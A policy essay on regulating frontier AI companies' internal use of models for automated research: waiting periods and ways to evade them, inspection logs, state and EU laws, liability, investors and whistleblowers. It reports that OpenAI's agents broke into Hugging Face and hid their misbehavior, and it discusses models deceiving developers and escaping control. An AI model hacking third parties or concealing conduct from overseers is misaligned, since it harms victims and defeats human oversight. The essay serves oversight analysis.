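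A company that announces its own waiting period, as Anthropic did, runs much less antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with a competitor, but it has no assurance about what its competitors will do. Without an exemption, antitrust law therefore encourages careful companies to act alone, and competition makes that kind of restraint the hardest to sustain.

### Ways around the rules

Even if developers reached an agreement, a company could quietly break it by exploiting the vague line between safety and capabilities research, which also makes Anthropic's 14-day wait hard to check. For example, Alaga and Schuett's scheme lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, both among the activities that a developer must stop and among the ways to make the dangerous model safer during the pause. The technique belongs on both lists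 because it makes models better behaved and more useful.

Amodei's wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so a company could also avoid it by calling a new model a minor update, or by releasing a long series of improvements that each seem too small to count. annawang's design handles such a series by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, rather than with the previous checkpoint. If an improvement of three points triggers the rule and each update adds one, the third update has to wait. A developer that wrongly says a model isn't covered would pay a penalty. The size of that penalty is undecided, but it would have to be larger than the value of the research the company gained.

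Hidden computing is the hardest breach to rule out. Pretraining would be difficult to conceal from anyone who can see the company's data centers and bills, but using a finished model for research takes far less computing. At $22 an hour per agent, the cost in Anthropic's project on AI supervision, a thousand agents could work around the clock for 60 days for about $32 million. That would be easy to miss at a company that has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. However, a fairly large number of employees would know, because somebody would have to copy the weights to computers outside the official records and researchers would have to use the results.

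Companies have more reason to cheat on stricter rules. In the lead model, if rivals recover a quarter of the gap each month, a company that secretly ignored a 60-day wait observed by the others would gain a lead of about a month. If everyone had agreed to stop using AI for research, a company that secretly kept a speed-up of 2 would gain a lead of four months. This is the best argument for modest waiting periods. They provide less extra time than a ban on automated research would, but companies have less reason to break them, so the agreement can hold even if cheating takes longer to detect.

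### What inspectors could see, and how soon

Embedded evaluators are the most developed of the proposed checks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic has said that it is giving six METR staff access to its premises and researchers. Someone with that access could check a log of research jobs to see which model ran each one and ask the researcher what the job was for, which no outsider could do with a published safety report.

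But this kind of access depends on company policy. Mother Jones compares the arrangement with bank examination and finds it far less independent. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's books, while METR needs Anthropic's cooperation and had to accept its redactions to the November report.

An evaluator who checks a waiting period would have much less to reveal. Rivals would only have to learn whether the developer kept the rule, which wouldn't help them with their own research. The evaluator would also need permission to tell them. Alaga and Schuett propose writing this permission into the contract between the evaluator and each developer. This would work only if the same evaluator, or several that trust each other, had access to all the developers, because an evaluator with access only to Anthropic can't tell Anthropic whether OpenAI is complying.

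Checks can also be too slow to enforce a waiting period. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is longer than a 60-day wait. If a new model were used for research from its first day, in violation of the rule, a review of that length could fail to reveal it until the wait was over. Frequent releases would make checking harder. Hammond extrapolated the trend in release dates and got a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubted that such a pace makes sense. At that pace, about 60 models would be in the waiting period at any one time.

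Software could do some of the checking faster than people. A developer could automatically log every job with the hash of the model that ran it, and a program could compare the log with the auditor's list of models still in their waiting period. If the log was complete, the program would catch a straightforward breach the same day. Nobody has tried these checks on a developer that was trying to cheat, so the times in this table are rough guesses.

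| Breach | What could reveal it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting model does capabilities research | Job logs with model hashes | Days with live access, months in a later review |
| Capabilities work goes under a safety label | An evaluator who understands the project and reads its code | Weeks |
| A new model passes as a minor update | Tests of every checkpoint | Days after the test |
| A research specialist scores below a general cap | Tests on the company's own research tasks | Weeks, if the evaluator chooses the tasks |
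| Agents run on computers outside the records | Employees, network logs, cloud or power bills | Months, or never |

Employees could fill some of the gaps. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programs through which staff could report a skipped test to an ethics board, an audit team or a regulator. Hundreds of people at the leading developers have publicly said that they worry about automated research running out of control. A company planning to hide a large research effort would have to keep it from them or trust them not to report it. That obstacle may be the letter's most practical effect.

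### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention shows that research can stay hidden for a long time when no one may inspect it. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons, but set up no inspections. The Soviet government signed it and then expanded its weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian medical research.

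In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause but couldn't prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

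Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, could hide behind legitimate work because the same laboratories and skills can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. AI developers could hide violations of an agreement in a similar way, since the same agents and chips can be used for safety or capabilities research. Secrecy also made the Soviet side more suspicious. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat and moved to the United States in 1992, later said he had believed that the Americans were secretly cheating too. A developer that can't see inside its rivals could easily convince itself that they are cheating.

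Checking AI companies would be easier in some ways. Their researchers can resign, change employers and speak to journalists, which Soviet scientists could not do freely, and several companies already accept some outside evaluators. But breaches would have to be found much sooner. It took fourteen years for an accident and a defector to expose the Soviet program, while in the earlier example of a repeated game with a large prize, an agreement would fail if a breach stayed hidden for more than about two months.

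Suspicion alone also had little effect on the Soviet Union. A member of the treaty that suspected another of a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet government had a veto. A developer that can end its evaluators' access at any time has much the same power, so an agreement would need to settle in advance who may investigate a suspected breach and ensure that the suspected developer can't refuse.

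## Laws, governments, investors and staff as outside pressure

Only a government can give investigators access that a developer has no power to withdraw. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI since 2025. All three require developers to write plans and file summaries about internal use, but none limits how much research a new model may do.

### What the laws require when a model stays inside the company

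California came first with SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, and it took effect the following January, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations.

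California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's own staff use never needs a report. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Two other duties do cover internal use. The developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it handles the danger of such a model getting around its overseers. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't see these summaries. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident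 that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model escaped its developer's control. Faster AI research doesn't count as a catastrophic risk in itself.

An earlier version of the bill was stronger. Lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosures, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

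New York lawmakers then replaced much of the RAISE Act with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Under the amended bill from the New York State Senate, a developer must file its summaries at least every three months unless the state agrees to a longer interval. It must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer could avoid it by keeping a research model entirely outside the state. Lawmakers also cut the penalties to a tenth of their original size and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

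Illinois went further with SB 315. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and many of its duties begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its framework, including the parts on internal use. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states, which require no independent audit.

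The EU AI Act ties most of its duties for general-purpose models to placing a model on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, also excludes a developer's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. Regulators could argue that a model used to build the next product is essential to it. Signatories to the Act's voluntary code of practice commit to assessing severe risks, such as loss of control, throughout a model's life, including during development. Together, the Act and the code can apply to the earlier internal use of a model that a company later sells in Europe, but they barely constrain a model it never sells.

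| Law | Is a model used only inside the company covered? | What the developer must do about internal use | Maximum penalty | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, through the framework and summaries; no public report | Publish a framework and follow it; send confidential risk summaries, normally every three months; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
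| New York RAISE Act | Yes, if the model has some connection to New York | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, as in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
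| EU AI Act and code of practice | Mostly no, unless the model also goes on the European market | Assess and reduce severe risks; signatories of the code do this from development onward | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible from August 2026 |

The incident rules have a high threshold. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. California's definition could still cover the attack, because it includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Martin writes that the agents hid their misbehavior, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the risk was materially higher.

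Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general to find violations. Illinois's audits partly address this, but the first can't happen before 2028. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that outperforms the top human experts is July 2027. Even if that forecast is a year too early, the audits would start at about the same time as the AI they are meant to help control is developed.

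### Promises with legal force and the size of the fines

All three state laws make it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework, which could give voluntary limits on internal use some legal force. If Anthropic put its 14-day wait into its framework, using a new model for capabilities research on day three would break the law. But the company could also remove the rule. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so Anthropic could start using the model for that research immediately, and the public might not learn of the change until about two weeks after the wait would have ended.

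The fines are small compared with the companies' revenue. A developer with annualized revenue of $65 billion takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be nearly $2 billion.

The two-developer game from earlier gives a rough idea of how large a penalty would need to be. In the case with a 5 percent chance of doom, where winning the race is worth 10, a developer gains 5 by racing if its rival limits internal use, and 9.5 if its rival races too. Suppose officials fine any developer that races. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If it is below 5, both developers still race. Between 5 and 9.5, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer limits its internal use if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 9.5, limiting is the better choice whatever the rival does.

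An expected penalty of 9.5 is almost as much as winning is worth. If officials caught only half of violations, the fine would have to be 19, nearly twice the value of winning. Legislatures are unlikely to set fines that high for companies that may be competing for trillions of dollars. Letting officials block a company from using a model is more promising because it removes the gain from racing, but they would still have to find out that the company was racing.

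### Why release is a poor trigger

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identified three weaknesses in the American and European rules of 2025. The scope of the rules is unclear, so companies can argue that an internal system falls outside them. Developers check a model at a single moment, although they keep changing the systems they use internally. Regulators also depend on the companies for information.

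The third weakness is especially serious for research automation. When a company releases a dangerous model, customers and outside researchers can find the problem and report it to the authorities. Nobody outside the company can do this for a research agent. The quarterly summaries help, but a model that finished training the day after a company filed one could work on its successor for three months before officials read about it. In the earlier repeated game, that delay is too long for an agreement to hold when the prize is large.

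A rule that takes effect when a model is released gives a company another reason to delay release. Keeping its best model private already protects the model from distillation, and under such a rule the company also avoids having to report on it. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* looks to other dangerous industries for a better approach. American rules on dangerous pathogens, for example, apply to laboratory work whether or not it leads to a product for sale.

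California's confidential summaries bring officials closer to this approach. Their confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also prevents rivals from learning whether a competitor is holding back, so the summaries do little to build trust between companies. A state office that received summaries from every large developer could publish a list of which companies had kept to their own limits, without revealing how any of them does research. None of the three laws requires such a list.

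### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei writes that the accord also encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators.

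The accord doesn't legally bind the companies. Congress didn't pass it, it includes no penalty, and no regulator can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. On the day he signed it, he also promised never to "stifle" AI.

Other laws could give the accord some indirect force. A developer that falsely claimed to follow it might violate California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Investors could also sue a listed company over such a claim. But these laws punish lying, and a company that openly left the accord would break none of them.

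### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed an early outline of a federal law that would regulate internal use directly. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
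2. A government agency, or a third party that the government approves, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, officials could follow a set procedure to block its release, its further training or its internal use.
3. Developers would have to take in embedded evaluators.
4. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would become law, and an agency could extend it.
5. Safety standards would rise with a model's abilities. Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model that had reached a certain level without meeting the standard for it.

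The second and fifth principles would change the most. No official in California, New York or Illinois can stop a company from using a model on the grounds that it's too dangerous. The fourth, a legal waiting period, would solve two problems that companies can't solve alone. It needs no agreement between competitors, so it avoids the antitrust problem, and each company would know that its American rivals faced the same rule. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

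The law would set minimum requirements, which states could exceed in most areas. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and says that following the law should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was already calling for a federal law in June 2025. When Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, he argued for a national disclosure rule instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He wanted the rule partly because companies might become less willing to disclose their practices as their models became more powerful. In November, Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the public report because it might help rivals, which is consistent with that concern.

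Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think the principles are too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei's waiting period would instead slow the research that leads to it.

The essay's timing may help. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. But a bill would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Altman suggested that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

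### Capture and trust in the regulator

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get the government to write rules that suit the company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made a similar argument about the November essay. Freedom Bunker reports his view that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers would let established companies write the rules and keep new competitors out.

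The state laws don't fit this description well. Their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so startups have few obligations under them. A waiting period would also slow the leader more than its followers. If AI makes research 2 times as fast at the leading company and 1.2 times as fast at a rival, the 60-day wait in the earlier example would reduce those speedups to about 1.76 and 1.15. If the rival recovers a quarter of the gap each month, the leader's lead would eventually settle at 2.4 months instead of 3.2.

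Sacks' suspicion is more plausible for other parts of Amodei's program. In September Amodei also called for measures against unauthorized distillation and better protection against model theft. Both would extend the leaders' advantage by making it harder for rivals to copy them. There may be good security reasons for these measures, but Anthropic would benefit either way.

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores worries that companies will ask for rules in public and prevent them in private, while Sacks worries that they will get the rules they ask for. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Bores' warning that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do another. Lawmakers could test both concerns by checking which specific clauses a company's lobbyists support.

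Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. According to Fortune, he complained that Amodei thought AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that companies should develop AI in the open if they want it to be safe. Nvidia sells more chips when AI develops faster, so there is reason to discount his opposition to slowing down. But his preference for openness is hard to reconcile with secret research by the most capable models, and it supports rules that would let outsiders see more of that research.

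Le Pogam also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is a fair criticism of a power to block internal use, because officials could use it against a company they disliked. The danger is greater when the rule requires more judgment. Officials need only a date and a log to check that a company waited 60 days, but letting them decide whether a risk is unacceptable, or whether to extend a wait, requires much more trust. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by letting companies appeal quickly to a court, requiring published reasons for each order, and making orders expire unless officials renew them.

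### China, international talks and chips

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's main argument against slowing down. "We can't pause," he said, because the Chinese won't, and if China got ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

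The effect of a waiting period on that lead depends on how Chinese developers keep up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. As with a company that waits alone, a 60-day wait would shorten the US lead by about a month if Chinese developers copy quickly and by almost five months if they copy slowly. Fast copiers depend on the leader's progress, so they slow down when the leader does. Bessent's argument is therefore stronger if Chinese developers make most of their progress independently rather than by copying.

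Chip controls are the main way to slow China directly. Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that he wants Congress to pass. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Location checks don't show what the chips are used for, since the same data center can serve customers in the morning and run research agents in the afternoon. They would therefore be more useful for enforcing a limit on total computing power than for enforcing a limit on research. Chip controls would support an American waiting period mainly by making the US lead over China large enough that companies could wait without losing it.

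Chip controls also make Chinese cooperation harder to get. Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei's plan asks China to join in safety measures while the United States restricts China's access to chips, which gives Chinese leaders reason to doubt that safety is the purpose.

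After Trump and Xi met, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The reporting channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would be used only after something had gone wrong. Nothing announced so far covers how either country's developers use their own models.

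The British prime minister has called for a global pact on AI. Such a pact could stop companies from moving their research to the least strict country. However, it would need inspections, or governments could sign it and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Liability and insurance

Tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, applies whether or not a company has released its AI system. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the damage from the July attack even though no customer was using the agents. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which can reveal work that outsiders would otherwise never see. Dean Ball, who now works on strategy at OpenAI, relied heavily on existing liability law in the federal bill he drafted in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. The bill also included disclosure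 rules and a three-year ban on certain kinds of state AI law.

But liability applies only after harm is done. A court could punish a company for what its research agents did to someone else's computers, but no one could sue a company for doing research too fast. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so liability also gives developers too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. Mowshowitz thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own, and Amodei wants regulation as well.

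Some lawmakers want to reduce developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Proving ordinary carelessness would no longer be enough to win a case over such harms against a developer that met these conditions. SB 315, the law that Illinois passed, leaves existing liability in place.

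Insurance could put pressure on developers' internal work before an accident happens. An insurer that had to pay for a breakout would want to know how the company monitors its agents, and could charge less if the company waited before using new models. Fire insurers have long inspected factories in this way. But developers don't have to buy such insurance, and insurers have little past data for setting prices. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. If lawmakers required cover for internal use, insurers would have a reason to learn how to inspect it.

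### Investors and securities law

Anthropic disclosed more about its internal research through its stock market listing than under any AI safety law. Both the training delay and the declaration on research automation appeared first in its filings. Companies selling shares must disclose what would matter to investors and can be sued for misleading them.

Disclosure rules for listed companies have limits. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares yet, and Altman has said that safety concerns would delay its offering. Alphabet, Google's parent, is so large that it might not have to disclose much about one research program. After a listing, most updates come in quarterly reports, which are as slow as California's summaries. The law protects investors, not the public, so a company can comply by warning investors that an activity might be dangerous and then going ahead with it.

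Investors push in both directions. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, and Martin thinks fear of such a reaction gives even companies that sincerely want to slow down a strong incentive to keep going. Anthropic's shares rose after Amodei's second essay, though other news that day could explain much of the gain. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, after Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software faster. Investors in those companies quickly saw this internal use of Claude as a competitive threat. If a company disclosed a large research speed-up, its own investors might reward it for the same reason, and disclosure would then do little to slow it down.

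### Staff who leave or speak out

Employees are outsiders' best source of information because they see the research as it happens. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, though he also thought Anthropic was trying its best. Amodei's first essay came out that weekend, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. Martin credits the essay, the Hugging Face attack and growing public concern, so it is unclear how much the resignation contributed.

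Coxon's warning moved the public debate but gave regulators no information about what any particular model was doing. Employees who want to report something specific need legal protection. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, while New York's act has no such protection. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous channel inside the company with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine credits Illinois with going further than California on this point. California's law is stronger in one way, because employees there can sue over retaliation themselves and recover their lawyers' fees, as Wilson Sonsini notes.

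Both states protect only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who notices that a model is doing research during its waiting period probably isn't one of them. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but breaking a promise that appears only in an essay may not be illegal. If the developer put the waiting period in its framework, the engineer could report the breach as a violation. Contractors, including any who run the computers, would still have no protection under SB 53 because California's lawmakers removed them from the bill.
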